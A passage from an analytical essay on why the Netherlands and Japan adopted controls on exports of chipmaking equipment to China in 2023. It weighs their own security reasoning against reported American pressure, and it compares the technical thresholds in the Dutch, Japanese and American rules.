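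The services also warned that exports not yet controlled could contribute to unwanted military programmes or human rights violations, create an unwanted dependence, or eventually weaken Dutch innovation. These dangers correspond almost exactly to the three goals of the chip framework, which is two years older, so the services may have borrowed its categories. If so, the cabinet and its advisers did not reach the same view independently.

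By their account, dependence is a security matter for ministers because a state that controls a scarce product can withhold it for political ends. The assessment gives the example of 2010, when China blocked exports of rare earth metals to Japan during a dispute over islands. It also notes that much of the world's chip production is in Taiwan, so a conflict there would disrupt supply chains the Netherlands relies on.

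None of this is a specific argument for licensing immersion machines. The chapter on economic security does not single out lithography, and the services wrote elsewhere in the assessment that China is not a direct military threat to the Netherlands, but that its rapid military build-up and unclear intentions could challenge international security. The Dutch security interest in the controls therefore depends largely on the security of Taiwan, the states around the South China Sea, and allies with forces in the region. That makes it hard to separate a Dutch judgment about the danger from a wish to support the United States.

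The assessment came out after the American rule, but the concern about China was older. The first edition, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV's *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren* of February 2021, already has a section on China's "structural and centrally directed" activities among the threats to economic security. AIVD director-general Erik Akerboom presented the agency's annual report for 2022 later still, in the month after the cabinet had confirmed the limits on ASML. Security Management covered it in *China is grootste bedreiging voor economische veiligheid* ("China is the greatest threat to economic security").

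### What Japanese advisers recommended before the American rule

Japan debated these questions earlier and more openly than the Netherlands did. A committee that advises the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on security export controls published a report in October 2019. In the summary, METI's *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会中間報告（概要）* (2019), the committee noted growing concern about China's fusion of military and civilian industry and argued that Japan needed to unite its economic policy with security.

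The committee's next report, METI's *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会中間報告* (10 June 2021), went further and compared the Wassenaar Arrangement with Cocom, the body through which Western states restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Cocom had 17 members and 11 target countries, and any member could veto another's exports. Its members also accepted that their controls might slow the targets' economic growth. Wassenaar is much larger, has no target country and gives no member a veto.

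The committee judged that Wassenaar had become too slow. AI, quantum technology and chips were gaining military uses, and some states were using civilian industry to pursue military dominance, but Wassenaar had so many members that they could rarely agree on new controls. The committee also did not want Japan to act alone, because a Japanese ban would be ineffective if other countries kept selling equivalent goods, and a series of national measures and countermeasures would leave companies unable to plan.

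The committee therefore recommended that Japan take the initiative in forming small groups of states that own a given technology and share policy aims. Each field would have its own group with common rules. The committee advised caution about purely national measures but did not rule them out if circumstances changed suddenly.

This fairly describes what the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking equipment less than two years later. The report is probably the best documentary evidence that Japan had its own reasons, since the committee wrote it 16 months before the American rule. The evidence is limited, though, because the committee recommended a form of cooperation and did not name any machine that Japan should add to its list in its advice on controlled goods.

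The committee also complained that rules which one country can change alone and apply abroad had badly damaged the business of Japanese and other companies. Its main example was the American restriction on supplying Huawei. According to a newspaper report it cited, Japanese companies had been exporting about a trillion yen's worth of goods a year to Huawei. China had responded with its own laws, so Japanese exporters risked breaking one country's rules by obeying the other's. Joint controls appealed to the committee partly because they would make American policy more predictable.

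Japan has an interest in avoiding the next sudden American rule, but American power created that interest. The recommendation therefore reflects both Japan's concern about military technology and its experience of American pressure on third countries.

In an October 2021 slide presentation, METI (2021) described a Chinese threat arising from military-civil fusion and explained that countries led by the United States were responding by trying to keep emerging technologies and advanced chips to themselves. The ministry's public statements in 2023 were less direct about China.

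### The economic security law and the National Security Strategy

Two broader Japanese documents from 2022 are often mentioned alongside the chip controls, but neither explains them. The first is the Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May. *Japan's Economic Statecraft* (Amano, 2023) traces the idea of economic security to Yoshihide Suga's government (2020–2021) and to several years of earlier discussion. Fumio Kishida's cabinet made it a priority after October 2021.

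The new law was a way to secure supplies for Japan, and observers expected it to make chips eligible for further subsidies as important materials, according to Teece and Linden in *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*. For the equipment controls, METI instead used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The subsidies had motives besides fear of China. Teece and Linden report that METI worried in 2021 that Japan's share of world chip production could fall from 10 percent to as little as zero by 2030, mainly because American industrial policy would draw production and suppliers away.

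Japan's cabinet adopted the National Security Strategy in December 2022, two months after the American rule. The strategy states that security now extends to the economy and that protecting it increasingly requires economic means. This gives export controls a place in Japanese strategy, but the document came too late to show what Tokyo would have done without the American example.

### METI's explanation in 2023

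Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister in charge of METI, announced the draft controls on 31 March 2023. In METI's English version, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), he said their purpose was to prevent military use. He said Japan was responding to a more severe security environment, supplementing the Wassenaar Arrangement and taking account of recent export controls in "relevant countries". He added that Japan had a responsibility to the international community as a country that owns the technology.

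A journalist asked Nishimura whether he had China in mind, as the United States openly did. He replied that he had no particular country in mind because the rule covered exports to all regions. He said he had exchanged opinions with the United States and the Netherlands, and that Japan was introducing what it considered necessary in light of those exchanges. He added that the measure was not intended to "follow suit with" the American one, since its content was different.

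A difference in content is weak support for that claim, because a government under pressure may well agree to part of what an ally wants, or adopt it in a form that suits its own law. His statement about all regions is accurate, and CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also stresses that the controls apply regardless of destination. But Toh and Ogura report in *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China* that exports to 42 places with recognised controls, including South Korea and Taiwan, face lighter procedures than those to about 160 others, including China.

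METI gave the same reasons when it issued the final rule on 23 May. Its official outline, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), again lists the export controls of relevant countries among the considerations. The ministry acknowledged that other countries' rules had influenced its decision, while its minister denied following any of them. Jiji Press wrote more bluntly the same day, in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), that Japan had fallen into step with the United States.

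CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security trade controls, supported the measure but found METI's account of it puzzling. In its comment to the ministry, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), CISTEC recalled the 2021 advice to act jointly and avoid purely national measures. Nishimura had instead presented the controls as measures Japan considered necessary. CISTEC supposed that METI chose this emphasis because the United States had moved first and alone, which forced Tokyo and The Hague to put their energy into denying that they were following Washington.

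CISTEC also asked METI what had changed, since the technology behind "advanced" chips was already five or six years old and the equipment had been traded on the world market without licences. It asked which technical factors now made the technology dangerous and which military capabilities it would strengthen. CISTEC suspected that the real purpose was to deter states that challenge the existing order by force, which the Wassenaar system was not designed to do. In its outline of 23 May, METI did not answer these questions and repeated its general statement about a severe security environment.

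The ministry has since used similar language for other goods. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), which covers a mixed group of critical and emerging products, also refers to Japan as a responsible owner of technology and to the prevention of military use. Because the ministry uses this language for so many decisions, the language does little to explain why it took any one of them.

### Who decided, and who could object

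In both countries, a minister made the rule under powers the law had already delegated. Schreinemacher issued a ministerial order, which needed no vote in parliament, and METI amended a ministerial ordinance. Both acted within their authority, so there is little doubt that each was entitled to agree on its state's behalf. This does not show whether parliaments and citizens had much influence on the agreement.

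Dutch members of parliament could question the minister and attend confidential briefings, but they could not use what they learned there in open debate. The outside body that reviews regulatory burdens did not select the order for formal advice because it expected only minor effects. The government estimated 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards, with one-off costs to business of €188,000 to €334,000. The cost estimate covers only paperwork, not any sales that companies might lose. The explanatory note mentions no public consultation.

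Schreinemacher sought support from other European governments, which could adopt the Dutch licence requirement under a provision that no state had yet used. She doubted that many would do so soon, since few had such equipment to control. Her successors continued to use ministerial orders to revise the list of goods, including for the change that took effect in April 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025).

Japan invited comments on the proposed rule from anyone, including companies in China, the country it would affect most, but did not need their agreement to adopt it. According to *中国半导体行业协会严正声明!* (2023), a report on the Chinese news site 环球网, the China Semiconductor Industry Association sent METI objections to each of the 23 kinds of equipment. It complained that the descriptions were vague and could disrupt the supply of machines for older chips. METI published the final rule 25 days after the association's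 statement, and the rule still covered 23 kinds of equipment.

### Why the date of a document matters

In 2023 The Hague and Tokyo would have published much the same security argument whether they believed it or were acting under American pressure, because admitting to pressure would have embarrassed them at home.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a text can prove. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that a government was convinced, in the sense that it would have adopted its rule without pressure, and that it was not. Suppose also that 95 percent of convinced governments and 90 percent of the others would publish a security justification along with the rule. Reading one then raises the probability of conviction only from 50 to 51 percent:

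0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

A paper written before the pressure began is stronger evidence that a government was convinced. If 60 percent of convinced governments would have written one, but only 20 percent of the others, the probability that the government was convinced rises to 75 percent. The Japanese report of 2021 comes closest to this case, although the American treatment of Huawei had already influenced it.

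The Dutch framework is weaker evidence of the government's conviction than its date suggests. By December 2020, American officials had been asking The Hague for some time to keep EUV machines from China, and the Dutch government had been doing so since 2019. The government may have written down principles it already held or come up with them to justify what it was already doing. If 40 percent of unconvinced governments would have adopted such a framework in those circumstances, the probability that the Dutch government was convinced rises only to 60 percent.

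For more than two years after setting its three goals, the cabinet did not require licences for immersion machines. In that time Russia invaded Ukraine, tension over Taiwan grew and the United States imposed its own controls. When Schreinemacher cited the "geopolitical context" in March 2023, she could have meant any of these.

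## Reports of American pressure, 2018 to 2023

Dutch ministers kept the content of their talks with the United States confidential, so most of what the public knows about American demands comes from news reports and interviews with officials. The reports go back to 2018, when the disagreement was about EUV machines.

### The EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which several news outlets identified as SMIC. American officials spent the following year trying to stop the sale. The main account of their campaign is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, an investigation from January 2020. Most of its sources are unnamed, but it gives the number of sources for each step of the campaign.

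| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The American campaign begins after the Dutch grant the licence | Two people |
| Following months | American officials look for a way to block the sale and hold at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch | Three people |
| Late 2018 and January 2019 | Defence officials from both countries meet at the Dutch embassy in Washington | Two people |
| Not stated | The US Department of Commerce audits the machine's American content | Two people, one of whom gave the result |
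| June 2019 | Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, urges Rutte to block the sale | Three people |
| 30 June 2019 | The licence expires unused | A public Dutch database |
| 18 July 2019 | Rutte receives a classified American intelligence report at the White House | One former US official |

The Americans had to ask because their own law did not cover the machine. It cost $150 million, and American law would have applied only if its controlled American parts were worth more than $37.5 million. The auditors found that the parts were worth less than that.

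Pete Hoekstra, then the US ambassador in The Hague, confirmed the campaign on the record. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad*, "We have made it very clear to the Dutch", according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, had told the same newspaper that week that the Netherlands should not bow to American pressure. It is therefore well established that the United States pressed the Dutch to refuse ASML's export licence, but less clear how much the intelligence report contributed.

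The licence had already expired when Rutte saw the report, but ASML had applied for a new one, and his visit fell within the eight weeks in which the Dutch authorities normally decide on a renewal. In January 2020 the foreign ministry was still considering the application, so the government had stopped the sale without announcing a refusal. Later accounts simplified these events. Van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022), in *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, wrote that Rutte agreed to a ban after seeing the report. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, put the decision before 30 June.

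Whatever the exact date, the Dutch government allowed the sale in 2018 and held it up in 2019. The prime minister, the machine and the Wassenaar entry requiring a licence were the same in both years, and the most obvious change was the American campaign. In November 2022 Schreinemacher told parliament that EUV was on the Wassenaar list and that this did not come from a bilateral deal with the United States. The listing explains why ASML needed a licence, but each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to approve a sale, so it does not explain why ASML stopped getting one.

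### Intelligence and a reported threat

Sharing intelligence can be an honest way to change an ally's mind. By Chwang's test, it does not bypass a person's reasoning, because the reader can judge the report. The sender chooses what to include, and a prime minister cannot easily check secret evidence. But Rutte had his own intelligence services, and the leading experts on the machine worked for a Dutch company.

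The Bloomberg journalists Baazil and Koc (2025) describe what the folder contained in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"). The folder's American writers observed that Chinese chips were several generations behind and argued that China could close the gap in one leap with an EUV machine. They insisted that this was a security problem, not an economic one, because the same chips work in telephones and in weapons. They concluded that a sale would greatly damage the American lead in military technology.

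Taken alone, the folder looks like an attempt to persuade Rutte. Dutch officials could check the technical part of the argument. But its conclusion was about American military strength, so to be persuaded, Rutte also had to believe that the American lead protected the Netherlands. Many leaders of NATO countries would have believed that without prompting.

According to the book, however, the Americans told Rutte that the machine must not reach China under any circumstances, and threatened to cut off certain American parts if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice". These parts included a laser that only Cymer in San Diego could make, and EUV production would stop without them. Rutte thanked the Americans, said he understood their position and promised a carefully considered decision.

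Reuters did not report this threat, and its reporters could not determine whether President Trump had mentioned ASML. Baazil and Koc write that the message now came directly from the president. Their sourcing appears stronger than that of Reuters, which relied on a single former official for its account of the meeting. They spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity, and say that every important revelation rests on several sources from more than one side. Readers still cannot tell how many of those people described this meeting.

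ASML called statements in the book "highly inaccurate" in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025). The company specifically denied that it had offered to act on a government's behalf or breached agreements. It did not address the White House meeting, which the book says only politicians and officials attended.

Carrying out the threat would have hurt chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which were also ordering EUV machines and would have received none without the laser. Rutte could therefore reasonably have doubted that the Americans meant it. But even a small chance of losing ASML's newest product could have outweighed a single sale. If the book is right, both the folder and the threat gave him reason to agree, and outsiders cannot tell which persuaded him.

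### From EUV to immersion machines

The United States next aimed to stop sales of immersion machines. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move toward "presumptive denial" of licences to export EUV and immersion machines to China. CSIS reproduces the passage. The commissioners wanted to slow China's production of 7 and 5 nm chips at scale, and to limit its capacity at 16 nm and below by making it harder for Chinese firms to repair or replace equipment. They considered chips at those nodes the most useful for advanced AI.

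The commission could only advise, but it set out the goal of alignment 19 months before the October rule, which used a similar threshold for logic chips. It left the allies little to decide because it had already chosen the machines, the target country and the licensing policy.

Talks between the governments may have started even earlier. In November 2022 Schreinemacher said the Netherlands had been talking intensively with the Americans about export restrictions for two years. If so, the talks began at about the end of 2020, when the Dutch cabinet adopted its framework for chip exports. This timing adds to the doubt about how independent the framework was.

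In July 2022, Bloomberg reported that Don Graves, the US deputy secretary of commerce, had made a more specific request on 1 June, asking Schreinemacher to ban exports of older DUV machines. Dassen, a member of parliament for the Volt party, asked her whether this was true. In her answer of 8 November, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), she said she could not discuss the content of the conversation because it was confidential. She therefore confirmed that she and Graves had spoken, and she did not deny the request.

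She also told Dassen that the two governments regularly discussed American policy initiatives and their consequences for Dutch companies. This supports the Department of Commerce's statement that it consulted allies before October. But Emily Benson of CSIS wrote in *Bargaining Chips* that the United States had sought its allies' support for months and failed to win it before publishing the rule.

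### What Dutch ministers said while they negotiated

After October the pressure became more visible. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by AJOT, that Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, would travel to the Netherlands in November. Its sources were not authorised to discuss the trip. On 22 November Koekkoek, another Volt member, told parliament that a high-level American delegation had visited the previous week and gone on to Brussels. Schreinemacher, who was answering her questions, did not dispute it.

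On 18 November, in the same week as that visit, the newspaper NRC published an interview with Schreinemacher. Bloomberg's report in the South China Morning Post, *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*, described it as the first time Dutch officials had publicly set out their position. Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment in consultation with partners such as Japan and the United States. WorldECR's *Dutch will restrict China chip exports ‘on their own terms’* (2022) quotes her as saying that the United States "cannot simply impose such changes on us" because "the Americans need us too". She also said that the Netherlands did want tighter restrictions and that a deal was possible within a few months.

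Her statements were part of a negotiation, and a minister who wants good terms will stress her freedom to refuse whether or not she has much of it. Her admission that she wanted tighter controls is more informative because it weakened her bargaining position. She might have made it to prepare Dutch companies and voters for a decision that was already close, but it still committed her in public to a control she could otherwise have presented as a concession.

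In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, Koekkoek doubted that the Netherlands was in a strong position and asked whether it was wise to take a first step toward the United States. Schreinemacher answered that she saw any restriction as a Dutch step for Dutch national security. Koekkoek wanted the European Union to negotiate as one, but Schreinemacher replied that the Netherlands might then give away DUV technology to the United States and end up worse off.

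This remark fits poorly with the claim that the decision was purely about security. If immersion machines in China had simply been a danger to the Netherlands, stopping the sales would have been a gain, but Schreinemacher spoke of them as an asset that other countries might trade away. She said she was defending economic interests as well as security, so she probably wanted a narrower control than the Americans did. In an interview that Benson quotes, the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, similarly warned against restricting trade with China "in an untargeted way".

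In December 2022, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told NRC that American pressure had already led the Dutch government to stop exports of ASML's most advanced machines, and that "ASML has already sacrificed" (Euronews, *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China*, 2022). Wennink knew the history of the EUV licence well, but he had a commercial reason to present any further limit as unfair.

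Asked about American pressure at his weekly press conference on 13 January 2023, Rutte said, "I don't experience it like that at all." As Euronews (2023) reported, he added that the Netherlands was a world player in this field and held such talks from a position of sovereignty. He said the aims were to keep modern chips out of weapons and to avoid dependence on other countries. Four days later he met President Biden at the White House. Biden also received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, that month.

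The final round took place in Washington on 27 January, under Jake Sullivan. White House spokesman John Kirby said that the talks also covered aid to Ukraine, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Van der Lugt later went further, claiming without a source that the US government had put its support for Ukraine on the negotiating table. If true, this would be the most serious threat in this account, since the war was Europe's most urgent security problem. Kirby's statement shows that the same officials discussed both subjects, which is normal between allies, but not that help with one depended on the other.

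### The case for coercion

Six weeks after the understanding, Van Gerven (2023) argued in the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips* that the word "deal" overstated how freely the Netherlands had agreed. The article, *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion*, drew on an investigation by Politico. By this account, the Americans first tried to win over the Dutch through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the United States and the European Union. That failed because the Union has no say over its members' national security. The Americans then turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Dutch refused to sign an agreement that singled out China.

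Van Gerven thought the foreign direct product rule then made further resistance futile. He believed the Dutch could either write their own controls and keep a little discretion, or have the United States block ASML's exports by itself. He had already warned in late 2022, in *US still in hot pursuit of ASML’s DUV shipments to China*, that "blunt-force measures" might follow if diplomacy failed.

Van Gerven's account is weakest in linking the American power to the Dutch decision, because he quotes nobody who made or heard a threat to use the rule. He also wrote as if the rule might already cover any product with American components, although the US government had not yet extended it to equipment.

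Still, a threat can work without being stated. Dutch officials knew about the Huawei case, and Schreinemacher told parliament that even the Americans had long been unsure whom the October rules covered. The threat reportedly made in 2019, which became public after van Gerven wrote, also makes it more plausible that American officials would use ASML's dependence on American parts as leverage.

His conclusion that the Netherlands had "little choice" goes too far, though. The Dutch refused to single out China, and the order they published in June names no country, so they could say no to the Americans on some points. The episode does not show whether they could have refused any limit on immersion machines.

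Analysts at CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that Schreinemacher's letter of March 2023 copied the main points of Sullivan's strategy almost word for word, which would suggest that American pressure was working. The letter does resemble the strategy, but by Schreinemacher's account the Dutch cabinet adopted these goals in December 2020, a month before Sullivan took office. If so, the Dutch could not have copied them from his strategy, though they may have taken the ideas from earlier American officials.

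### The case for consultation

Allen and Benson called the agreement "a major diplomatic achievement" for all three countries. In their view, the Biden administration gambled by acting first and succeeded because it treated its allies with care. It consulted them before designing the rule, accepted losses for American companies before asking the Netherlands and Japan to do the same for theirs, and kept the talks secret, as the allies wished.

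Each of these claims has support, but none of them shows that the allies were free to refuse. By Benson's own account in *Bargaining Chips*, the Americans asked for the allies' agreement, did not get it and went ahead. This consultation was better than no warning, but the allies also learned from it that their refusal would not stop the policy.

Lam Research, an American equipment maker, expected the controls to cut its 2023 revenue by about $2.5 billion. Estevez called going first a "down payment" that showed the Americans had "skin in the game". Accepting such losses made the US government's request fairer and its security concern more believable. But it also gave the government a stronger motive to press the allies, because the losses would have been pointless if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the American sales. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was confident that the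 allies would "follow our lead".

The secrecy that the allies wanted would have been just as useful for hiding threats, so its value as evidence is small.

Allen and Benson thought the US government had probably also helped to win Dutch and Japanese support by restricting American supplies to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese lithography company, in December 2022. Benson told Swanson that both countries feared foreign competitors would replace them if they left the Chinese market. The restrictions made that less likely by holding back a Chinese competitor, and so improved the terms on offer, as in ordinary bargaining.

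The two readings are compatible. Allen and Benson describe how the US government behaved, and van Gerven describes what it could have done if the talks had failed. A government can be patient and courteous in talks with a country that knows it could be penalized for refusing. Judging whether the Dutch agreed freely would require knowing how likely they thought a penalty was, but no Dutch minister has said publicly what the cabinet expected to happen if it refused.

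### The thinner record for Japan

Journalists paid much more attention to ASML than to Japan's equipment makers. Swanson reported that the United States had been pressing both the Netherlands and Japan well before October 2022, but she described no specific demand or threat to Japan, and the Japanese government did not respond to her before publication. American trade officials said in October that they expected both countries to adopt similar rules soon. This is good evidence that the United States asked Japan to act, but weak evidence that it did anything harsher.

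Some signs suggest that Japan was easier to convince. Dassen's questions of September 2022 mention in passing that Japan supported a ban on DUV exports, although Schreinemacher did not confirm this in her reply. Japan and the United States had also held a ministerial meeting in May 2022 to seek closer alignment of their chip policies. Van der Lugt and van der Putten thought a joint ban was an obvious commercial choice for Tokyo because it would hurt ASML more than its smaller rival Nikon. They inferred this from the market and cited no Japanese official.

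Benson reported that the Japanese government was asking its industry which restrictions were workable and watching what the European Union and South Korea would decide. It is hard to tell from this how willing Japan itself was, because a reluctant government would wait in the hope that others would refuse first, and a willing one would also wait if it followed the 2021 advice of METI's committee not to act alone.

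The case for coercion is weaker for Japan, mainly because nobody has reported a threat like the one Baazil and Koc describe. There may have been none, or Japanese officials may have been more discreet or had fewer journalists asking them. Tokyo had also already seen from the Huawei restrictions what American export law could do, so a threat may have been unnecessary.

### What unnamed sources could know, and who benefits

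Unnamed sources were reliable about events. According to TechNode's (2022) summary, Bloomberg's sources said in early December 2022 that Dutch officials were planning new controls as part of a deal with the United States, possibly as soon as January. The governments reached their understanding in January, although the Dutch rules took effect only in September. The parliamentary record also contains evidence of the visit by Chhabra and Estevez and the meeting with Graves. Reports that several journalists obtained separately, and that later events confirmed, deserve nearly as much trust as official statements about what took place.

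Motives are much harder to learn in this way. An official who sat in the Cabinet Room on 18 July 2019 could know what the Americans said, but not what led Rutte to his decision weeks later. More sources do not always help, because three members of one delegation may repeat the same briefing. A report of a secret threat is also hard to disprove, because the officials who could deny it are usually bound to silence.

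Almost everyone who spoke had something to gain:

- Dutch ministers looked stronger at home if the decision was sovereign, but a story of American pressure could help them in Beijing, where it moved some of the blame to the United States.
- American officials could claim credit for toughness in one version and for skilful diplomacy in the other.
- ASML could use past pressure as an argument against new limits.
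- Van der Lugt wanted the European Union to consider using its law against economic coercion, for which the Netherlands had to be a victim.
- The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote in January 2023 that the United States was trying to "coerce its allies" against their own economic interests, which allowed it to condemn the policy without treating the Netherlands as an enemy.

Remarks that go against the speaker's interest are therefore stronger evidence than the others. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) quotes Dick Schoof, a later Dutch prime minister, as saying in January 2025 that "the Biden administration pushed very hard", though he maintained that the two countries "are aligned" on China. His remark about the Biden administration contradicts Rutte's account, but Schoof took office in July 2024 and may have been referring to more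 recent demands.

On 15 January 2023, two days before Rutte met Biden, Schreinemacher said on Dutch television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules. But in the same interview, according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*, she said the United States had "justified worries" that advanced chips could end up in military use or be turned against the Netherlands. This remark hurt her bargaining position, and a minister who was only looking for reasons to refuse would not have conceded the Americans' main argument just before the talks. She may well have shared their worries and still wanted ASML to keep selling most of its immersion machines.

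## How the Dutch and Japanese rules differ from the American ones

The order Schreinemacher signed in June 2023 let ASML keep selling its older immersion machines to China without a Dutch licence. Japan's ordinance of May 2023 covered immersion machines old and new, while the American rule of October 2022 listed none. Such differences might mean that the allies used their own judgment, or only that they bargained for exceptions or lacked the legal power to copy the American rule.

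The table compares the rules in force on 1 September 2023. The American column shows the October 2022 rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish its revision, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), until late October.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment listed | 11 kinds, all for deposition | 6 entries: EUV pellicles, machines that make them, lithography and three kinds of deposition | 23 items across six processes |
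| Immersion lithography | Not listed | Newer machines only | All machines |
| Finished chips | Advanced chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| Named target | China | None | None |
| End use | Licence for any item under American jurisdiction that will help an advanced Chinese fab | No control specific to advanced chips | No control specific to advanced chips |
| End users | The Entity List, which names companies | No list | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction |
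| Persons and services | US persons need a licence to support advanced fabs | Only services linked to weapons | Only services linked to weapons |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs | Case by case | Case by case, with a lighter procedure for 42 destinations |

The American rule depends largely on what the Chinese plant makes, while the Dutch and Japanese rules depend on the machine. A general-purpose American tool needed a licence to go to a Chinese plant making 14 nm chips, but an older ASML immersion machine did not need a Dutch licence to go there. The American tool could go to a plant making 28 nm chips without a licence, but a Japanese immersion machine needed one whatever the plant produced.

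### The Dutch list and the overlay threshold

The order, which the Staatscourant published with its annex, requires a licence to export the following from the Netherlands to any place outside the European Union:

- EUV pellicles, thin films that keep particles off a photomask;
- machines that make these pellicles;
- lithography machines that meet certain tests of precision;
- machines for atomic layer deposition, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time, if they deposit the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
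- machines for epitaxy, which grow a crystalline layer of silicon or silicon-germanium on the wafer;
- machines that use plasma to fill gaps of less than 25 nm between metal wires with insulating material;
- software specially designed to develop, produce or use this equipment;
- technology necessary for the same purposes.

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the important change was to the rules on immersion machines. The lithography entry sets two conditions for machines with a wavelength of 193 nm or more, one of which is that they can print features of 45 nm or less. The Dutch government took this limit and the formula for calculating feature size from the Wassenaar list, but set the formula's constant k at 0.25 instead of 0.35.

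| Machine | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k = 0.35 | Smallest feature at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry argon fluoride | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion argon fluoride | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |

With the lower constant, a 193 nm machine meets the condition if its numerical aperture is at least about 1.07. A dry machine cannot reach that, because the aperture stays below 1 when there is air between the lens and the wafer. The new constant therefore covers immersion machines but not dry ones. Japan made the same change. METI kept the older entry, with its constant of 0.35, and added a separate one with 0.25.

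The other Dutch condition is a maximum "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one that the same machine printed earlier, and the chuck is the table that holds the wafer. Overlay matters most when a fab exposes a layer several times. Suppose the fab wants lines 40 nm apart and prints every second line in one exposure and the rest in another. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm to one side, the distances between lines alternate between 38.5 and 41.5 nm. Larger errors cause more of the chips to fail.

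Two immersion machines with a numerical aperture of 1.35 can both print 36 nm features according to the formula, so both meet the first condition. If one has an overlay of 1.4 nm and the other 1.6 nm, only the machine with the 1.4 nm overlay meets the second condition and needs a licence. These overlay figures are invented, but the threshold did divide ASML's products in this way. The company announced that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later models.

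Better overlay makes a machine more useful for making advanced chips, so the condition has some connection with the danger the cabinet described. But it is hard to see why a machine just above 1.50 nm should be harmless. Schreinemacher did not justify the figure in the explanatory note. She wrote that the licence requirement would affect only a small part of the companies' product range.

### Japan's 23 items

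Japan's list is much longer. METI divided it by process, and the ordinance and its summaries describe what the machines do.

| Process | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove residues, oxides and other contaminants from the wafer |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down metals such as cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, silicon layers, insulating films, or the reflective layers of EUV masks |
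| Annealing | 1 | Machines that heat metal wiring in a vacuum to close gaps in it |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines, machines that coat and develop resist for EUV, EUV pellicles, and machines that make the pellicles |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut very deep, narrow holes or three-dimensional structures, including some that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
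| Inspection | 1 | Machines that look for defects in EUV masks and mask blanks |

The count of 23 items against 11 is a poor measure of how much further Japan went, because a single Japanese item can cover many kinds of machine. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft amendment, estimates that one deposition item, which has ten subdivisions, covers at least 95 percent of the American equipment list. That item would have been enough to prevent most backfilling.

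The American list did not include the other ten deposition items or anything in the remaining five processes. Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, observed that Japan's additions were mostly machines in which Japanese industry is strong. Japan therefore restricted its own companies in products that the United States had not listed.

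The United States could already use its end-use control to stop American versions of many of the machines on Japan's list from reaching advanced Chinese fabs. Japan had no such control, and a longer list was the obvious substitute, so the list's length does not necessarily mean that METI was more worried about these machines than the Bureau of Industry and Security was. CSIS had also predicted before the rules came out that the United States would ask each ally to pursue the same goals in the niches where its own companies were strong. The longer list is therefore evidence that Japan did more than the minimum, but not that it acted on its own initiative.

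### The same definitions in two languages

Three of the Dutch entries have close counterparts in the Japanese ordinance. Both governments define the epitaxy machine as one with several chambers that hold a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or an inert atmosphere, a chamber for cleaning the wafer, and a working temperature of 685 °C or less. Both define the atomic layer deposition machine as one with, among other features, a source of aluminium and a vessel designed for temperatures above 45 °C.

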